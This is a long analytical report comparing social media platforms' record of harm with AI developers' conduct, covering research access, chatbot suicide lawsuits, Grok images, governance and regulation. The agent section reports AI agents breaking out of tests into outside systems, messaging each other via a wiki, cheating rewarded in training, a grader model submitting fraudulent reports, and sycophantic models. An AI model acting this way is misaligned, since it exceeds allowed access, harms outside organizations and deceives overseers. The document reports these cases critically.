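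The second route opened in October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the first day for TikTok's data on paid political content in the 2024 Romanian election, a subject of clear public interest, as they describe in *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Ireland's regulator turned them down almost four months later on five of seven grounds. They had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves for treating a legal procedure like a grant application. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports, from a conference talk, that none had succeeded by mid-September.

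The route for researchers to get public data has existed for longer, and the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. X has since promised, in an action plan, to provide free access and to end its contractual ban on eligible researchers using software to collect public posts. It has until mid-January 2027 to do so. The Commission accepted the plan, although the board of national regulators found it insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

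Researchers who are given access to company data may still get an unrepresentative sample. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports an audit that used dummy accounts during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections. The auditors saved every post that Instagram and TikTok recommended to those accounts, then requested the same posts through the companies' research tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they broke the rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. A researcher who relied on the official data would therefore find fewer rule-breaking posts than TikTok's users had seen.

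Both tools also left out labels the platforms attach to posts, such as those marking a post for less distribution. Researchers can therefore study users' behavior more easily than the ranking system's effects on them.

### Who pays for the research

Money may push research in the same direction. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. Only 20% of the 295 papers showed a tie anywhere in their text, so more than half of the papers with ties did not reveal them. Papers with ties also got roughly twice as much attention from other academics, the press and policymakers.

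A "tie" can be slight. A paper about Facebook might count because one author co-wrote a different paper with a Microsoft employee three years earlier. The study also didn't check whether papers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. It did find that these papers were concentrated in research on why people share false news and scarce in research on how platforms behave. Companies might be funding the topics that suit them. Or researchers might be working where they can get data, which would produce much the same pattern without anyone intending it.

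The experiments on the 2020 election can be sound even though Meta funded them, because outside academics controlled the analysis. But the number of papers for and against the platforms depends partly on what the companies made it possible to study.

### Scoring what companies publish

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that takes no money from the companies it rates, compares them on the same questions whether or not a scandal has broken. Its 58 indicators cover how a company manages human rights risks, freedom of expression and privacy. One question is whether the company publishes how many government demands for user data it receives. Full disclosure earns 100 points, partial disclosure 50 and none 0, and the programme averages the results.

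The April 2022 scorecard of 14 companies ranked Twitter first, with 56%. Amazon did about as badly as the Chinese company Tencent, although Amazon appears far less often than Meta in most accounts of online harm. The method can therefore identify poor performers that the press criticizes little.

The scores also have an obvious weakness, because they depend on published policies. Twitter scored 56%, but that gave no protection when Musk bought the company that autumn and dismissed most of its staff. A good score is evidence that a company has told people what to expect, and it gives them something to hold the company to, but it does not measure whether fewer people come to harm.

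### Is this the new tobacco?

One of Meta's own researchers feared it would be compared to the tobacco companies for keeping quiet about evidence of harm. The comparison is worth making in detail.

Tobacco executives knew more about the harm their product did than Meta's executives did, and with more certainty. Large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, a cigarette maker, wrote in a private memo that the company was in the business of selling "an addictive drug". Meta's researchers had teenagers' own reports and one short experiment that the company disputed. This evidence was reason for concern, but it fell far short of showing that the product killed people.

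Tobacco and technology companies look more alike in their concealment. In January 1954 the cigarette companies published a joint statement in hundreds of newspapers promising to support research into smoking and health, then spent decades paying for work that cast doubt on the link. In 1994 seven chief executives told Congress that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive. Facebook gave senators a narrowly true answer about teenage girls and didn't disclose its experiment. But there is no public evidence that the large platforms jointly ran a campaign of that length to deny a settled scientific finding.

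Regulators have also moved faster than they did on tobacco. Congress required a warning on cigarette packets in 1965, 15 years after the main studies, and gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco only in 2009. Tobacco companies reached their big settlement with American states in 1998, for $206 billion over 25 years. Meta settled about seven years after its slide on body image, for a twelfth of that sum.

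The comparison between social media and tobacco fails mainly because the products differ in how harmful and how useful they are. Cigarettes kill up to half of the people who keep smoking them, and a smoker who quits loses little of value apart from the pleasure and the relief of a craving. Social media's average effect on mental health is small, and the same app may carry both a bully's messages and a flood warning. A tax that halved messaging might therefore do more harm than good, even though one that halved smoking would be a great success.

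Cars are a closer comparison in that they kill tens of thousands of Americans a year, yet hardly anyone wants to abolish them. A 1966 federal law imposed safety standards on privately owned carmakers, and deaths per mile driven have since fallen by about three quarters. Better roads, better trauma care and less drunk driving account for part of that fall.

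## Are AI developers repeating the record?

AI developers have dealt with the general public only since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, whereas the records of carmakers and cigarette companies go back generations. Courts have yet to decide most of the accusations against AI developers, but there are already enough cases to test the claim that they share the features that led the platforms to fail.

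### Chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. In May 2025 a judge let most of the case proceed and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That November, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 both companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

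The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a Californian who died at 16 in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI replied that Raine had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. The case was heading for a jury in July 2026, according to Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026).

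Other families have followed. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes a Canadian mother's lawsuit in June, and in October Tech Justice Law (2026) filed a suit over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the states' claims closely follow their case against Meta. The states accuse OpenAI of promising parents safety it didn't deliver, collecting children's data without proper consent, and making its models flattering and humanlike so that users come to depend on them. No court has ruled on these claims.

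The evidence in such cases is better than in most cases about Instagram, because OpenAI has a complete record of what its chatbot wrote to each person, and the replies came from the company's own product rather than from another user. This also makes Section 230 a weaker defence.

A transcript still can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and the number of lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users at the time, that was:

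800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some users may be alive because it persuaded them to call someone. But OpenAI knows that more than a million people in danger use ChatGPT every week, which is a good reason to expect the company to take great care in how ChatGPT answers them.

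### Meta's rulebook and Grok's pictures

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which ran to more than 200 pages. Meta confirmed that it was genuine and removed the passages allowing such conversations after Horwitz asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with company policy.

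The document shows that senior staff reviewed and approved the rule, so nobody could blame its wording on an unpredictable model. It doesn't show how often chatbots talked to children this way. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

xAI's Grok can edit photographs and post the results on X. From late December 2025 users asked it in huge numbers to undress women in pictures, or to put them in bikinis, and Grok often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From the sample it estimated that about 3 million were sexualized and that some 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. The two statements don't quite contradict each other, because the group's category also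 included people in underwear or swimwear.

On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. A spokesman for Britain's prime minister objected that this made creating unlawful images "a premium service". Five days later X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. The European Commission opened one on 26 January.

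xAI's own model made the pictures, so the cause of the harm is clear. The company could also have prevented it easily, since it added restrictions within about two weeks of the outcry and other developers already had them. Governments reacted within weeks, whereas critics of the platforms usually waited years for a government response. But the women in the pictures couldn't delete the copies that strangers had already saved.

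### Agents that got into other people's computers

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, for example by searching the web and running programs. Developers test agents in environments that are meant to be sealed, but in 2026 some agents got out of them.

The largest known case began as a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Many of the tasks were extremely hard, and the AI agents looked for the answers elsewhere. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own network. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and told Hugging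 Face and the public the next day.

OpenAI had received warnings. In late May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another. A security alert followed on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the agents' message board, and it calls the whole affair a "warning shot".

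The cause resembles one in the platforms' record, because in both cases engineers optimized for a number that only partly measured what they wanted. During training, OpenAI's software had sometimes rewarded agents that got the right result by cheating, because it scored the result and did not detect the cheating. Nobody at OpenAI wanted agents that break into other companies. Twitter's ranking system likewise promoted angry replies, whether or not anyone at the company wanted it to.

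On 19 June, another OpenAI agent, which lacked the safeguards of the public models, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the inbox that the agency running Medicare keeps for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

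OpenAI's email reached Australia 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54 days, which is worrying for a different reason. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse, since one phone call would have been enough to tell Australia. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

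After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and continued even though it recognized that the target was real. In a different incident, a newer model stopped when it realized its target was real.

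Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. The false instruction supports that view, but the fact that one model carried on is evidence against it, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. The company said it was arranging for METR, the evaluation organization, to review the evidence.

The three cases compare as follows:

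| Case | Earliest intrusion | Developer identified it | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 19 June | by 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic and three organizations | April | 24 July | 27 July, though it couldn't reach one of them |

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of which it had discovered or disclosed months late. The company says it has since cut agents off from the live internet during training and tests. CyberScoop adds that serious alerts are now supposed to reach staff within 30 minutes, and that work stops automatically if nobody resolves them. The 19 cases include one from 6 October, after OpenAI had announced these reforms, in which a model it uses to grade other models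 tried to submit fraudulent reports.

### Who is investigating

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots, earn money from them and protect minors. The agency uses such orders to gather information, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the agency had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law.

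The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins that month. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies, but it is preparing formal investigations that could open in December 2026 or slip to January (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and the agents were in tests when they broke out, so lawyers disagree about whether it applies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

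Australia plans to create an AI regulator and require companies to disclose AI breaches, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). At present, companies largely decide for themselves what to report. After outsiders revealed that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, the company said AI developers had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

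### Does a chatbot need your attention?

The platforms' trouble began with advertising, which made every extra minute of attention worth money. A chatbot that lives on subscriptions has a different incentive, because each answer costs its maker computing power. Leaving out fixed costs, the monthly profit from one user is:

subscription: price − cost per message × messages

advertising: (advertising revenue per message − cost per message) × messages

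Suppose an AI company can either charge $20 a month or show advertising that brings in two cents per message, and each message costs one cent to answer. With subscriptions, a user who sends 300 messages a month brings in $17 of profit, and one who sends 1,500 brings in only $5. With advertising, the first user brings in $3 and the second $15. The subscription business therefore makes more money when a subscriber gets her answers in fewer messages.

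OpenAI is adding advertising to its existing business. In 2024 Altman called advertisements a "last resort", but in February 2026 the company began testing them in ChatGPT for American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see users' conversations. The same month, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of advertisements and that the company would explain any change to that policy. Managers can withdraw these promises, as they could those of earlier technology companies.

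Subscriptions don't remove the incentive to please users, because people who enjoy a product are more likely to renew. In April 2025, before ChatGPT had any advertisements, OpenAI released an update that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they wrote. The company later explained that it had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in trials liked it, so OpenAI released it, then withdrew it within days. The company might have foreseen the problem, since a thumbs-up is similar to a "like" on social media.

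### The race

In JBizNews' *I helped build Facebook and saw it go wrong*, an early Facebook employee recalls that every social media company told itself that if it didn't do something, someone else would. He thinks AI companies reason the same way. The pressure may be even stronger in AI, because people who switch from ChatGPT to a rival lose little besides some saved conversations, while people who leave Instagram lose touch with friends. Easy switching gives customers more power to punish a bad product, but it also makes developers more afraid of releasing their next model late. And customers have no reason to leave over harm to others, such as a break-in at another company.

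OpenAI's behaviour after the Hugging Face incident fits both views. It paused some work and delayed a new model, Astra, and doing so was surely expensive. Yet by 7 September it was releasing Astra, though its own researchers and outside experts had warned that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor (Fortune, 2026).

### What outsiders get to see

AI developers are more open about danger than the platforms were. When OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release new models, they publish long reports on what the models can do and how they misbehave in tests. Among the organizations that Claude entered, those that could be reached hadn't noticed, and neither had Medicare's administrators, so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about these incidents. OpenAI also let two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate what had gone wrong with its models and publish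 their own report. Meta's unpublished experiment on people who left Facebook, by contrast, came to light only through a lawsuit.

This openness is valuable, but it has limits. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, made the first public announcement, and outsiders exposed the wiki. The companies choose which cases to describe, so a count of published incidents reflects their candour more than their safety. A developer with no incident page may not have looked for any. AI developers also understand their own systems less well than the platforms did. Meta's managers could learn what their ranking system rewarded by reading its code and weights, but OpenAI's engineers can't read a model that way and needed weeks to work out why theirs had behaved as it did.

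### Tests, speed and second chances

Platforms mostly tested new features on live users and measured engagement. AI developers test for dangerous abilities before release, which is an improvement. But these tests are only useful if companies take the time to do them. The Raine family alleges that OpenAI limited safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, to a week. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that staff felt pressure to finish that quickly. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted the launch had been stressful.

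In the agent incidents, the tests themselves did the damage, which is a problem the platforms never had. Unlike a feature Facebook is still building, an agent under test can harm people outside the company, and a law that applies only once a product is on sale would not cover that harm. The victims also fit the idea of an externality better than most Instagram users do, because none of them had any dealings with the test.

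These break-ins did modest harm. The fear is that more capable systems might do much worse, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and the platforms' record is a poor guide to that danger in one important respect. Facebook could fail in Myanmar, hire Burmese speakers and do better, though people suffered terribly in the meantime. Societies have usually learned to regulate dangerous products in this way, by watching them go wrong. Enforceable limits on Instagram came about seven years after Meta's slide on body image, and ChatGPT is only four years old. OpenAI's agents took about two days to go from a set of leaked login details to controlling parts of Hugging Face's systems. If a harm is fast and can't be undone, a remedy that arrives after the first disaster is too late, even if the company is sorry and the regulator is competent.

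### Does a different kind of company behave differently?

OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual legal structures, which their founders chose partly to stop investors from pushing safety aside. If those structures work, the record of ordinary companies may not apply to them.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making arm in 2019, which the nonprofit's board controlled. In November 2023 that board used its power and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were on their way out. The board had all the legal authority it needed. But the staff, who stood to make a great deal of money from a share sale then being arranged, could walk out, and Microsoft was ready to hire them. (Many of them also thought the board had behaved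 badly and explained itself worse.)

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft, and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general also secured a requirement that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety. They also secured the power for a safety committee of the Foundation to stop the release of a model.

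On paper this is stronger than anything at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. If the committee held back a profitable model against the managers' wishes, that would be good evidence that the arrangement works. The managers had their own reasons to delay Astra after a hacking scandal, so that delay would count only if it turns out that the committee insisted on it.

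Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. That status alone gives the public little protection, since in Delaware only shareholders can sue to enforce the company's public purpose. A company can also drop the status, as xAI, then a Nevada benefit corporation, did in 2024. CNBC reported the change more than a year later. Anthropic's distinctive feature is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and have the right to choose a majority of its directors.

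The Trust also has a weakness. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' agreement. Its value therefore depends on who holds the votes, and Founder LLC was to hold just over half of them after the stock-market listing. The Trust was also in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. The trustees may have agreed with that decision or been unable to prevent it.

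Results are the better guide, and so far they suggest that corporate structure helps only modestly. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Google, an ordinary listed company, matched OpenAI and came close to Anthropic, while Meta and xAI did worse. This suggests that a company's performance depends more on its leaders and their priorities than on its charter, so it may change when the leaders do.

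### A chief executive's warning

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warns that companies like his might use powerful AI to seize power. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he ranks who might do so. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first and, after several kinds of state, writes that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", which he admits is awkward for him to say. He includes them because they control huge data centres and the best models, know most about how to use them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. They lack a state's legitimacy, and much of what they would need to do would be illegal, but he thinks a company could use its chatbot to manipulate its users.

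Amodei, who works in the industry, also judges AI companies by their record on children. He writes that some have been so negligent about the sexualization of children by current models that he doubts they will manage the risks of future ones. He is criticizing his competitors, which is a reason for some caution.

His remedies include laws that force developers to be open, close scrutiny of how AI companies govern themselves, and public commitments by the companies not to do things such as stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. For the last remedy, the public would have to rely on the kind of promise that Anthropic itself revised a month later.

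## Does the record show that private companies should not control powerful AI?

Dario Amodei wants governments to restrain companies like his own, and some critics would go further and replace the owners. Replacing them would help only if the new controller did better, which is the last of the five claims in the "look at what they did" argument. The evidence so far bears on that claim only indirectly. Nobody has run Instagram as a public agency, so we can't compare Meta's failure rate with that of a public operator.

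### The case against the companies

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that it matters less whether ChatGPT is useful than whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society. In 2023 newcomers seemed about to disrupt the market, but two years later, by AI Now's account, the main developers were still the technology giants, Musk's xAI, and two companies the giants had backed. AI Now therefore wants a "zero trust" policy, with firm limits on the most harmful uses, rules for every stage of an AI system's life, and no company evaluating its own work.

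That is a case for strict law and less AI, not for state-owned AI. AI Now also criticizes governments that adopt AI. It faults New York City for spending millions of dollars on flawed AI tools in its MyCity project, and it calls the work of DOGE, the federal cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in 2025, a power grab.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, argue from the companies' record that governments should build AI. Their 2023 essay, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, lists scandals at Google, Twitter and Facebook and concludes that the companies are "demonstrably untrustworthy". They admit that the US government does not perfectly protect people's data or the public interest either. But they compare the companies' actual behaviour with how a public programme might be designed, and the companies would also look better if judged by their plans.

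In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, proposing nationalization, which means transferring a company or its key assets to state ownership. Under their plan, national laboratories would develop the models, and public utilities would run the data centres, much as they run water and electricity. The models would be open, carry no advertising and be trained only on properly licensed data. Executives would get no large severance payouts, and researchers would have to accept civil-service pay or leave.

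The proposal applies only if investors turn against the companies. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so investors haven't done that yet. The condition matters because the US Constitution requires the government to pay owners a fair price for property it takes, and a failed company would cost far less than one worth a trillion dollars.

### Governments with similar power

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what a democratic government can do with an automated system of its own. From 2015 its welfare agencies searched for overpaid benefits by comparing what people had reported with their tax records. Benefits depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the software spread the total evenly:

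assumed income per fortnight = yearly income ÷ 26

If a woman truthfully reported no income and drew benefits for half the year, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the other half, the software assumed she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The agency then billed her for the benefits, and she had to find old payslips to clear the debt.

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging had no basis in law. The government stopped using it only in late 2019, when it was about to lose in court. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

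Officials knew of the problem, and the obvious remedy was to ask for the fortnightly figures before sending a bill. The case involved no shareholders or advertisements, but it had the other features that supposedly explain the platforms' failures: the budget gained at other people's expense, and the outside check came five years late. Public ownership therefore removes one motive for ignoring harm but can leave a similar one in place.

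Government officials have misled the public too. In March 2013 a senator asked James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Three months later Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Clapper's answer was arguably more misleading than the one Facebook gave senators about teenage girls. An official oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation, and Congress ended it in 2015.

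Private ownership gave callers little protection, though. Phone companies handed over the records under secret court orders.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused, according to the summary of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

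The government did much more than end a contract. Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company and declared it a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the cost at billions of dollars in lost business.

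Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and won only one case. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. She wrote that officials had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges also worried that a model might shut down in the middle of an operation.

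On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026) expects that it will probably do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Anthropic argues that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish any American company that refuses its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

People who fear state power can take the government's dispute with Anthropic as a strong argument for private control. A government that owned Anthropic would not have needed to threaten it, and the public might never have heard that anyone objected. But the dispute also resembles Musk's decisions about Starlink, in which the head of a company limited what an army could do. Anyone who approves of Amodei's refusal but not Musk's needs a reason other than preferring one cause to the other.

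There are two decent reasons to judge Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon differently from Starlink's limits on Ukraine. Anthropic had written its limits into a contract that the Pentagon could read before signing, while Ukrainian troops found out about Starlink's limits during operations. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, whereas Ukraine had no second satellite network. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment. That quick replacement also weakens the argument for private control, because one company's refusal does little to restrain a state if a rival will sign.

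### Do rival companies keep power in check?

Defenders of private control say that competition spreads power. With several developers, customers and employees can leave, and no single manager or official decides what AI everyone uses. The Pentagon's quick switch to OpenAI supports this argument, at least for customers. The evidence against it includes Google's illegal search monopoly, large investors' stakes in their own competitors, and the pressure that led several developers to weaken their promises to pause. Competition limits what a company can do to its customers, but it may also push every company to release its models sooner.

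Defenders of private control also doubt that the state could build and run powerful AI well. In the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, writes that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". He recalls that Healthcare.gov, the American government's health insurance website, failed at its launch despite years of preparation. He also predicts that legislators would fight over where to put the data centres, and that a president could influence which newspapers a state model relied on.

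Healthcare.gov is a weaker example of government failure than it looks, because private contractors built most of it. Schneier and Sanders can also point to government research in spaceflight and nuclear power. Still, AI developers depend on a few thousand people whom rivals are eager to hire. In 2023, OpenAI's board could not govern the company once most of the staff threatened to leave, and a ministry paying civil-service salaries would be more vulnerable to such a threat.

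### Light rules or binding ones

The least disruptive option is to let companies mostly regulate themselves. The arguments for it are that people benefit greatly from free services, companies move quickly, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins they could probably have hidden. But the history of self-regulation is strong evidence against it, because companies tended to keep their promises only until doing so became expensive.

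Binding oversight leaves the owners in place and gives outsiders the power to inspect, fine or stop them. The best evidence for this approach comes from comparing companies with similar owners. Other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked, and a rule could have required every provider to have them. TikTok paused its rewards scheme within days of a threat from the European Commission. Meta accepted age checks and an outside auditor in its agreement, after years of criticism had failed to secure either.

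The record also gives reasons for caution about regulation. Remedies for the platforms usually took years, and some of the terms Meta won could burden its smaller rivals. The dispute with the Pentagon raises the worry that an official with the power to block dangerous models could also use it against a company that has annoyed the president. An independent agency, published tests and quick appeals to a court would reduce that risk but not remove it.

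### What the law requires now

American law on frontier AI consists mostly of state disclosure laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with revenue above $500 million. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

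Short reporting deadlines would make a difference. A 72-hour rule covering the Medicare breach would have required OpenAI to report it by 15 August 2026 at the latest, 26 days before it told Australia.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers, though these powers may not apply while a model is still being tested.

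Congress has passed nothing comparable. By mid-September 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the floor of the House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three most serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws:

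- **The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions do to outsiders.

Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

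The companies are trying to shape these rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon at great expense eight months earlier, so one brave decision by a company isn't enough to show how far it can be trusted on its own regulation.

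### Private inspectors

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects a central government regulator to be too slow for a technology that changes every few months. He proposes a mixed system instead:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that can show expertise and independence from the industry.
2. Each body publishes safety and security standards. Developers may choose to join one, which then audits them every year.
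3. A certified developer can't be sued for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. A developer loses this protection if it breaks the standards or acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.
5. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke their licences.

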